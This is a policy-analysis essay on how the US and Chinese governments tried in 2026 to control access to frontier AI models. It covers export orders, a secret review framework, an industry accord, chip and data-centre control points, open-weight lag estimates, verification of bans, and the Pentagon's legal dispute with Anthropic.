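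The administration was divided. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic, warned at the end of June that the country would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril".

### Approved partners and a secret rulebook

In July CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that a new federal programme, Gold Eagle, would decide which partners could have early access to new models. According to Quartz's (2026) summary of the report, a company would need Washington's approval before bringing a partner into a launch. Washington would take over the choices that Anthropic had made for Glasswing and OpenAI for its own consortium, Daybreak. The White House replied that participation was voluntary (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*).

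Officials finished the review framework in early August and decided not to publish it. Even allied governments did not know whether they could be trusted partners, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together some of the contents from people who knew of the discussions:

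- The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, but a person familiar with the briefing thought that officials had not clearly defined either condition.
- Companies can submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days before its release.
- Officials keep the model in a high-security environment, and the company's own employees have only limited access to it.

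If the last of these is accurate, officials could for a month use a model more freely than the people who built it. That would go further than many proposals for regulating AI, most of which focus on what a company sells and barely cover how it uses a model internally.

The framework appears to exclude open-weight models, including the Chinese models that worry U.S. officials most. Smaller American developers of open models are glad to avoid the review but fear that customers will prefer products that seem to have the government's approval.

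The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described a place among the trusted partners as perhaps one of the most sought-after things in corporate America. In October, Conner still could not determine which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

Conner's phrase "a de facto licensing system" had been in circulation since the June order. It is fair in one respect, since licensing relies on the threat of consequences for going without a licence, and every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic. But the American system gives companies little of the security that a real licence provides. A licensed rocket company knows the conditions it has to meet and can rely on its permission while it meets them. Anthropic told officials its plans and heard no objection, yet lost its product three days after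 launch.

### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had ordered agencies that day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to break into other systems. An internal team would check that the monitoring worked, an outside auditor would assess it, and independent board members would oversee the arrangement.

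The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. It contains no rule about who may use a model, so it does not change how tightly AI is controlled. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), thought the White House had gone in the opposite direction from its June order.

On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on a timetable. According to CNA (2026), each company should have its internal team and external auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim for their board committees to meet by then to review compliance. Stan (2026) reported the same timetable on 6 December in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The companies will choose and pay the auditors themselves, which California's expert panel had wanted to avoid.

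The accord did not replace the secret framework, so officials may still want to delay a model even after the company satisfies its auditor.

### China

China's government has considered going further than the United States. The Commerce Ministry reportedly discussed options with Chinese developers that went as far as barring public release. That could amount to confinement if the state and chosen companies kept using the models, whereas a ban on foreign access would be an export control.

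Whatever the ministry decided, Chinese companies kept publishing weights. Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max later that month without releasing the weights, but this is weak evidence of state pressure, because a company that wants to charge for a model has a commercial reason to withhold them.

The US and Chinese governments have so far worried about different kinds of release. The US has concentrated on closed American models, each of which it can shut off by writing to one company. Several Chinese developers give their models away, and neither government can withdraw a model once that happens.

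### Where the measures fall on the scale

| Measure in 2026 | Control in law | Control in practice | What the public experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's limits, from April | No special rules | The companies chose the users | A wait for a version with safeguards |
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | No special rules | Voluntary review | No immediate change |
| Commerce Department order, 12 to 30 June | Export control | A shutdown, then a list of approved users | No access to Fable 5 |
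| Request to OpenAI, June | No special rules | Close to licensing | A 13-day wait for GPT-5.6 |
| Gold Eagle and the August framework | No special rules | Close to licensing, if the reports are right | Possible delays of a month or more |
| White House accord, 29 September | No special rules | Companies police themselves | No change |

The only binding measure in the table is the Commerce Department's order, which lasted 18 days. Anthropic's own caution delayed public access for longer. The company released Fable 5 nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview.

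No measure reserved a model for the armed forces. Even when access was narrowest, the approved list included private companies as well as federal agencies. By then the Pentagon had told its forces to stop using Anthropic's models, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to keep them for military use.

### How each side can read 2026

People who expect confinement can point to how easily the government acted. Herd had predicted that officials could control an AI company just by telling it what they wanted, without owning it, and a phone call and a letter were enough. Leicht had predicted that officials would reverse only part of each restriction. They lifted the June order but kept the early access, the tests and the influence over partner lists. Aschenbrenner's forecast was less accurate. Mythos alarmed Washington roughly when he expected, but the government regulated sales instead of starting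 its own project.

People who expect AI to reach everyone can answer that both state restrictions lasted less than three weeks, while restrictions on many older technologies lasted decades. Stronger models than Fable 5, including GPT-6 Astra, have since gone on general sale. Access to the fuller versions has also widened. About 50 organisations had it in April, and since October any qualifying security professional has been able to apply for it. But the public still does not have a version without the safeguards.

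The events best fit mixed control, with tiers of access that the state can interrupt. Supporters of mixed control mostly wanted it written into law, but the tiers exist without those rules. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues for a review agency, created by statute, that could order remedies short of a shutdown. Critics fear that industry would capture such an agency. Rasser replies that capture has already happened without an agency, since in June one company's unverified claim was enough to remove another company's product. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors a bill called the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian body to conduct the reviews in public.

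All three readings rest on a few months of evidence about one kind of danger. The classified tests measure hacking ability, and delaying a model's release gives defenders time to repair their software, after which officials have less reason to hold the model back. If a model could help someone design a pathogen, nobody could protect a whole population in 30 days, so officials who delayed its release might not see a good moment to end the delay.

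## Can access to AI be held?

If officials never found a good time to release a model, they would need a way to restrict access to it permanently. Access to nuclear weapons can be restricted because building one requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think advanced chips could play a similar role in AI. Other plausible control points are large data centres, model weights and skilled people.

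| Candidate | Scarce? | Visible? | Easy to copy? | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Yes, only a few companies can make them | Hard to follow after sale | No | Whoever buys or rents them |
| Large data centres | Yes, each costs billions of dollars | Yes, even from orbit | Slowly, with enough money, chips and electricity | Mostly American companies |
| Weights | Only until release or theft | No | Yes, within hours | The developer, and later anyone |
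| Skilled people | Yes | Partly | Slowly, by training more | Nobody, since they can change employer |

### Chips and data centres

No country makes the best AI chips alone. Woodward and Rogoyski note that even the United States and China rely on foreign suppliers, including Taiwan's chip factories and the Dutch company that leads the market in chip-printing machines. Washington has restricted China's access to the best chips since October 2022. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), which summarises work by the research group Epoch AI, projects that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1/25 as much computing power this year as the American company Nvidia.

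Huawei's main difficulty is a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China can supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. American chip exports could narrow the gap faster. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 at the earliest.

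Unlike uranium, chips have no civilian grade. Reactor fuel does not work in a bomb, but the chips that run commercial AI services can also train a dangerous model. The main difference between the two uses is quantity, since training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips working together.

Large clusters of chips are hard to hide. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws 130 to 180 megawatts. The capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

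*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) shows how much an outsider can learn about one site. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest. Cottier and Bye bought satellite pictures and measured the cooling equipment, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. They estimated that four buildings could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Similar buildings in another part of the campus had few cooling towers, so those buildings probably held no powerful AI chips. Water vapour above a tower and signs of spinning fans suggested that the site was running.

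The pictures could not show the chips, so Cottier and Bye estimated them from Huawei's sales, assuming that a chip starts work four months after its sale. Their estimate is the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central figure is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, and even the top of the range is about an eighth.

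The United States' lead in models is much smaller than this advantage in compute. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, an article on the Russian trade site ServerNews, summarises a study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The institute finds that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training as China, yet the best Chinese models trail by only about 6.5 months. It attributes much of China's success to distilling larger models, including those of other companies.

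Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which controls on chip shipments alone do not prevent. By the institute's count, foreign data centres supply more than a fifth of the computing power available to China this year, and will supply nearly a third in 2027.

### Weights and people

Weights are far easier to move than chips. In July the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which take up about 1.56 terabytes according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware). They would fit on a portable hard drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer them in about three and a half hours.

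Running Kimi K3 is harder because the recommended equipment includes 64 or more specialised chips, so most people who want to use it have to go through a hosting company. Hosts can log requests and close accounts, which gives governments some control even after a release. But a host in another country can serve the same model, and an organisation with enough chips does not need a host.

The US government once tried to control model weights directly. In January 2025 the Biden administration put export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models if their training had used more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect.

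Skilled people are scarce, and Woodward and Rogoyski put research staff at a quarter to half of the cost of developing a frontier model. A government can vet researchers or restrict their travel, but it cannot take away their knowledge. China already has many skilled researchers. Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent and that a shortage of compute holds them back. Anthropic gains commercially from restrictions on its Chinese rivals, but the gap in chip production supports its argument. The shortage of skilled people matters more for smaller countries, which cannot hire as many researchers as the leading companies.

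Training is therefore much easier to control than copying. A developer has to gather thousands of chips and power them for a long time, so officials can find the site and cut off its chips or power before the work is finished. Copying takes hours, and outsiders can't see it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that nobody can contain a model's weights once they are public, so one release or theft is enough to end control. A government that wants to confine a model has to act while the only copies are on the developer's servers.

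### How far behind are the open models?

The open-weight gap is the time open models take to match closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score on a common index. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap had grown by a day each day since. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

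Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, put it at 4.4 months in September.

The gap can be larger than average in the abilities that worry officials. In July, British and American government testers tested Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that involved attacking known software flaws. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the most capable closed models averaged 20. It got all the way through a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less help from those models.

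Raschka's measure starts when a closed model becomes publicly available, but its developer may have had an equally capable model in private for some time. Anthropic, for example, announced Mythos Preview nine weeks before it sold a model of that class to the public. The gap between the strongest model in existence and the strongest one anybody can download is therefore longer than 93 days.

### How long one ability stays confined

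Suppose a company finishes a model with a new ability on 1 January 2027, and the government keeps the model from the public. If open-weight developers match that ability L months later and publish their weights, the ability is no longer confined, even if the government still restricts the original model.

- With a lag of three months, anyone can download the ability from 1 April.
- With a lag of six months, the date is 1 July.
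- With a lag of nine months, it is 1 October. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Chinese models could fall this far behind as American companies and officials restrict distillation and chip rental.

The lag may also change. Let r be the number of months that open developers need to cover one month of the leader's progress. The leader reaches a new ability t months from now, and the followers reach it after L + rt months, so it stays confined for

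L + (r − 1)t months.

With L = 6 and r = 1.5, an ability that the leader reaches in two years would stay confined for 6 + 0.5 × 24 = 18 months. If r is below 1, the followers are catching up. Mozilla estimated that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. That gives r = 0.71, and a gap of 4.4 months would close in about 15 months. But Mozilla campaigns for open models, and the lags in Raschka's list show no steady narrowing. Meta's Llama 3.1 came out 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, Kimi K3 95 days and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days.

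A government could always have abilities the public lacked if the leading company kept improving its models. If the company finished a stronger model every two months and the lag were six months, about three models' worth of abilities would be confined at any time, but each ability would stay confined for only about six months. That may be long enough to repair software that a model can attack, but it is much shorter than the decades for which governments restricted satellite photographs or the precise GPS signal.

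This calculation assumes that the followers are free to publish, but governments can stop them too. The United States and China have about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI and produced all fifty top-ranked models. If Beijing stopped its companies from releasing weights, the lag would rise from Kimi's three months to Ergo's six. If Washington then stopped Amazon and other American developers, the public would have to wait for a leak or a release from a third country. Together, the two governments might delay the spread of an ability by years, whereas either one alone can delay it by months.

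According to Business Standard's *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism*, Chinese legal scholars met to discuss a law that might let Beijing limit frontier AI systems to domestic release or withhold them from the public. China has not imposed such limits so far, and its companies gain customers and influence abroad by publishing their models.

### Would other countries build their own?

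Woodward and Rogoyski expect even America's allies to duplicate its AI, as Europe duplicated GPS with Galileo, because an ally's promise not to cut off access is never fully credible. After the US order in June, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski think the problem is worse with AI, because private companies own the models and also have obligations to shareholders and creditors.

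Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that if frontier AI gives its owners a decisive advantage and allies cannot rely on the United States, any reasonable country would want its own frontier AI, "however high the costs". Leicht had disputed those premises but thought the evidence for them was growing.

Countries may well want their own frontier models and still fail to build them. Woodward and Rogoyski supply much of the evidence for this themselves:

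- Britain's main public AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, and a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.
- The European Union plans four or five sites of about 100,000 chips each, while Colossus 2 has about 550,000. Europe would import the chips.
- The United Arab Emirates has reportedly deployed about $148 billion in AI investment since 2024. It still depends on American chips, and accepted limits on its cooperation with China to get them.

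They conclude that no state apart from the United States and China is on a credible path to independent frontier AI.

Satellite navigation was easier to duplicate than frontier AI because the system to be matched changed little. Once Europe had enough satellites in orbit, Galileo could do much the same job as GPS. The cost of a frontier AI training run, by contrast, has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, a country that matched the leaders this year would need to spend about 12 times as much on a training run to match them two years later.

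Older abilities are much easier to reproduce, because better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise most countries to store open weights and buy enough hardware to run them. Many governments would then hold copies that neither Washington nor Beijing could withdraw. Woodward and Rogoyski add that controls that eventually fail can still harm a country locked out for months or years.

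Washington might also resist duplication by friendly countries. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Leicht considered what would happen if other countries released open models about four months behind the American ones. Terrorists and hostile states would get them, and American companies would have only about four months to sell each model before a free one undercut it. Leicht doubted that anyone could persuade the Americans to accept this.

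Allies are therefore unlikely to break a monopoly on the newest models by building their own, but they could make older models very hard to confine. Only China has built models close to America's, and it did so before the June order.

### Can a lead protect itself?

Rivals might never catch up if a state could use its lead in AI to protect that lead. By using its AI to speed up its own research and watch its rivals, the state might keep r above 1 for everybody else. Each new ability would then stay confined for longer than the last.

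The evidence so far mostly suggests that access to AI can't be held. A 16-fold advantage in training compute has produced a lead of about half a year, and the main open models have not fallen steadily further behind since 2024. However, people still did most AI research during those years. If AI systems do most of it in future, a country with 16 times as many chips might run 16 times as many artificial researchers, and its lead could start to grow.

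Distillation and chip rental have also helped the followers, and the leader can restrict both. Tom's Hardware reports that the US Commerce Department has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and that the Chinese developer Zhipu has allegedly postponed releases because it could not get enough chips. If the followers' lag passes nine months during 2027 and keeps growing, a self-protecting lead will look much more plausible.

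A lead in AI would not let American officials enter a Chinese data centre, though. AI could help them analyse satellite pictures and shipping records, but they would need Beijing's consent or very good spies to track chips that China makes and uses at home. A rival that expected to be shut out permanently might also attack first. Hendrycks and colleagues think states would sabotage a bid for monopoly. Frontier data centres are fixed targets, and their size makes training easy for an enemy to disrupt as well as easy for a government to control.

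It is also unclear how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be to slow down safely, and nobody had a clear answer. The same uncertainty would make it hard to know when a lockdown was secure.

### Checking a ban

A ban would avoid the contest for a lead, but each side would have to know that the other was obeying it. Dumbacher observes that arms control has historically relied on observable tests, quantities or uses of weapons. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground, and a chemical attack leaves victims and traces. Training or using an AI system may leave no outward sign. Dumbacher doubts that these methods will work for AI, and notes that states have never restricted automation by treaty, although armies have used it since the Second World War.

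That objection applies less to training than to use. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers rather than warheads, partly because satellites could count silos but could not see how many warheads each missile carried. Similarly, outsiders can find data centres but have to estimate their contents. Cottier and Bye's highest estimate for Horinger is almost four times their lowest.

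| Check | What it could show | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures and power records | Where large sites are, and roughly how much power they use | Which chips are inside, or what they are computing |
| Records and location features for chips | How many registered chips a site has, and whether they have moved | Smuggled chips, or chips from a maker outside the scheme |
| Inspectors inside a site | Whether its logs and equipment fit the declared work | Secret sites elsewhere, or copies of weights |

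Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are more hopeful than Dumbacher. They argue that governments can constrain how companies develop and release frontier models in ways that independent auditors can verify. Such a scheme would need inspectors, because training a forbidden model can look the same in satellite images as serving millions of customers. Companies would resist showing outsiders their most valuable methods, and armed forces, which a ban must also cover, would resist even more. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union violated it for years in laboratories that could pass for civilian ones.

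Belfield proposes access to advanced chips as an incentive. This works best on countries that cannot make their own, so it will have less effect on China as Huawei's chips improve.

Any ban that relied on finding large sites would also become harder to check over time. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 12,500 in two years and about 1,600 in four, assuming the training run lasts as long. At today's prices, 1,600 chips would cost roughly $50 million to $80 million. Inspectors would then have to look for sites that a university could own, instead of a short list of enormous campuses.

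## Would governments want to confine AI, and may they?

A government that could keep the strongest models to itself might choose not to, because it would lose customers, allies and researchers. It would also need legal authority, and no American law was written for this purpose.

### What exclusive use would gain and cost

Armed forces can use a model that is also sold to the public, so exclusive use helps them only by denying the model to others. That advantage can be large in hacking. The Cairo Review cites reports that the NSA used Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Chinese engineers with the same model could find and repair those weaknesses first. But American banks and hospitals often run the same software, and without the model they would be left with the same flaws. The advantage is smaller for work such as translating documents or ordering spare parts, because a rival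 can download a slightly older model that does these jobs nearly as well.

Confining AI would first reduce the companies' income. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and still made an operating loss (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its 2025 Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, or about $25 million a quarter. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year.

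Anthropic needs revenue from those customers to fund its next models. It has committed $895.4 billion to computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within 12 months, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it will need growing sales or more money from investors who expect sales to grow.

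The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly 0.3 per cent of American output in each of its three main years. The same share today would be about $95 billion a year. Anthropic's commitments for the next 12 months come to nearly three-quarters of that, and it is one of several companies building frontier models.

The US government could probably afford an AI project that worked only for the armed forces. Such a project would need less computing power than Anthropic, which uses much of its own to serve customers. But taxpayers would have to pay for what customers now finance, and the government would also have to settle with Anthropic's suppliers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* lists commitments to Broadcom, Google, SpaceX and Amazon that add up to more than $500 billion.

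A government could avoid most of these costs by withholding only the newest models, but even short delays would hurt the companies. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, and a 30-day review would use up a quarter of that lead. Sales would not stop once a free model caught up, though, because customers also pay for reliability and support. The delay might also slow open developers, since some of them train their models on the outputs of models sold to the public.

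The state would also lose tax revenue, mostly from businesses that use AI models to grow, since an AI company that makes losses pays little tax on profits. Foreign researchers might leave if they could not work on the newest models, a restriction the June order briefly threatened. Foreign customers might leave as well. The Cairo Review expects that unpredictable American restrictions would make Chinese open-weight models more attractive abroad, because the US government cannot switch them off.

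China's government has more power over its companies, so it has less need to seize them. Its "AI Plus" policy aims to spread AI through industry and public services. According to the Cairo Review, taking over a leading laboratory could drive away engineers and slow its work. The Review predicts that Beijing would consider tougher measures if a company became indispensable and resisted guidance, or in a crisis such as a war over Taiwan. Even then, officials would probably start with tighter licences and guaranteed access for the state.

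### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 was about the terms on which the military could use a model that others could also buy, not about taking AI for the military alone.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon permitted offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

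In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions on the use of Claude with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the label and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

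Hegseth had demanded full access for the military but had not demanded that Anthropic stop selling to everyone else. When the talks failed, the Pentagon moved to stop using Claude. Anthropic could still have lost many private customers because of the ban on contractors' use of Claude. Government lawyers later told the court that contractors could keep using Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

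The Pentagon's supporters made the serious argument that commanders face uncertainty if a supplier they depend on keeps control over lawful military uses (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). But OpenAI's Pentagon contracts also bar mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). So the limits alone probably don't explain why the department treated Anthropic so harshly.

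Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws to apply the label. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The law in that case concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would. She concluded that officials had unlawfully punished the company for criticising them.

An appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other label on 25 September, by two votes to one. The law in that case also covers the risk that a supplier will "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that manipulation did not require bad intent. The majority focused on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the opinion as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law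 covered a contractor that openly enforced its own restrictions, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

Both rulings stand for now. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the rest of the federal government can use it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case, because it has reversed similar rulings in the executive's favour three times since 2018.

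Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) raises a concern about how far the Washington ruling extends. If the mere ability to alter a product makes its supplier a risk, officials could apply the label to many companies they dislike. That would give the government strong leverage, but not the power to decide who else may buy a model.

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump signed on 5 June, directs security agencies to give their staff the strongest models and to adopt only reliable and controllable systems, according to a summary by the Congressional Research Service. The agencies are also to help companies protect data centres and AI technology, possibly through shared intelligence and joint testing. These closer ties could make a later restriction easier to enforce, but the summary mentions no plan to reserve any model for the state.

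### When using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department based its 12 June order on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which it had already sent Nvidia a similar letter about sales to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the June order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The Act also covers technical knowledge that a foreigner receives inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. It is much less clear that using a model counts as one. An engineer who sees controlled designs learns how to make something, whereas a customer who sends Claude a question gets an answer but not the weights or the training method. Rasser considers the legal ground shaky and cites the Harvard Law Review's point that the software never leaves the American server. From 2009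 onwards, the Commerce Department had advised cloud companies that letting foreigners use software on a server does not normally export it.

Officials could reply that some answers contain controlled technical knowledge, such as detailed help with a weapon. This is a reasonable argument for restricting those answers, but a weaker one for denying all foreigners help with ordinary tasks such as spreadsheets.

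Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer whose Canadian staff had lost access, brought the first challenge on 23 June, arguing that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority". The government lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide. Anthropic chose to cooperate with officials instead of suing, according to Mondaq.

A future order would also be harder to contest because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary law that lets people challenge federal agencies in court. A challenger would have to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, not merely that they acted unreasonably.

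Even if the June order was lawful, the Act leaves large gaps in any attempt to confine AI, because it gives officials no power to stop Americans from using an American model in the United States, and the export rules generally exempt software that anyone can download for free. Mondaq reports that since the June order Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect citizenship information, so American customers might keep their access under a second order.

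### Compelled contracts and government shares

The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the President put military orders ahead of a company's other work. In 2023 President Biden used it in an executive order that required AI developers to report their safety tests and large computing clusters. Trump cancelled that executive order in January 2025.

Hegseth threatened to use the Act for much more than reporting. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may refuse a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who rejects its regular terms. Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold a version of Claude without limits on surveillance and killing. The Pentagon could have answered that it already had the model. Judge Lin noted in her order that the limits existed only in the contract and that Anthropic could not enforce them technically.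 No court has decided the question, because Hegseth used the label instead.

The Act comes closer to confinement when applied to computing power. The President can direct scarce materials and facilities to defence. But to control a material's general distribution to civilians, he must find that it is scarce and essential, and that the military cannot otherwise get enough without severely disrupting the civilian market. AI chips might meet that test in a war, but a finished model probably would not, because the Pentagon can run its own copy without reducing the supply for anyone else.

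A government can also gain influence by buying or accepting shares. In June Trump said he wanted to discuss government stakes with AI executives. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI then proposed giving the government a 5 per cent stake worth about $42.6 billion. The government already has stakes in Intel and US Steel.

An ordinary 5 per cent holding would not let officials decide who may use a model, but a special share with a veto might, if the owners agreed to issue one. The government has no general power to demand shares, and it would have to compensate the owners if it took shares from them. As a shareholder, it would also lose money by confining the company's products.

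| Power | What officials could compel | What they could not compel |
|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act | A licence before foreigners receive a model, if using one counts as an export | Limits on Americans at home, or the recall of published weights |
| Defense Production Act | Priority for military orders, and in a shortage a share of computing power | Exclusive use of a finished model, in all likelihood |
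| Supply-chain laws | The removal of a supplier from defence work | An end to the supplier's other sales |
| Government shares | Whatever the shares' voting rights allow | The surrender of shares without compensation |

The United States has no statute for AI like the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made the government the only owner of bomb materials and made weapons knowledge secret from the moment it was created. Officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced, so they normally cannot classify a model that a company builds with its own money. The Invention Secrecy Act applies only to people who seek patents.

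### What a new law or a war would change

Congress could give officials the missing powers. A licensing law that survived a free-speech challenge could cover Americans as well as foreigners, and it could apply before a developer publishes weights. Rasser wants Congress to create emergency powers designed for AI so that officials don't have to stretch export law. According to the Cairo Review, a draft bill on superintelligence from Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures". The Cairo Review interprets this as contingency planning, not an immediate plan.

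A war would strengthen the government's position in court even if Congress passed no new law, because judges hesitate to interfere with the military during one. In April the Washington appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's label on Anthropic. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply "during an active military conflict". In September the court excused the department for labelling the company before hearing its side, citing the start of the Iran war.

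But judges' deference has limits. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. Congress let the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953.

The President's emergency powers over radio stations also cover wire communications, and lawyers disagree about whether those powers extend to the internet. If they do, a president could shut down an online AI service after proclaiming a war or a threat of war.

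The new Congress will probably act on AI, but the proposals so far would not reserve models for government use. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats, too few to override a veto. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

Representative Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand safety incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build their successors. Her Republican co-author has not yet agreed to the changes. Members of both parties also want to use the annual defence bill to tighten limits on chip sales to China, and one version would permanently ban remote access to the most advanced chips.

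Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become Speaker in January, has not ruled out a special House committee on AI. Lau and colleagues note that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against the idea because it would take work away from their own committees.
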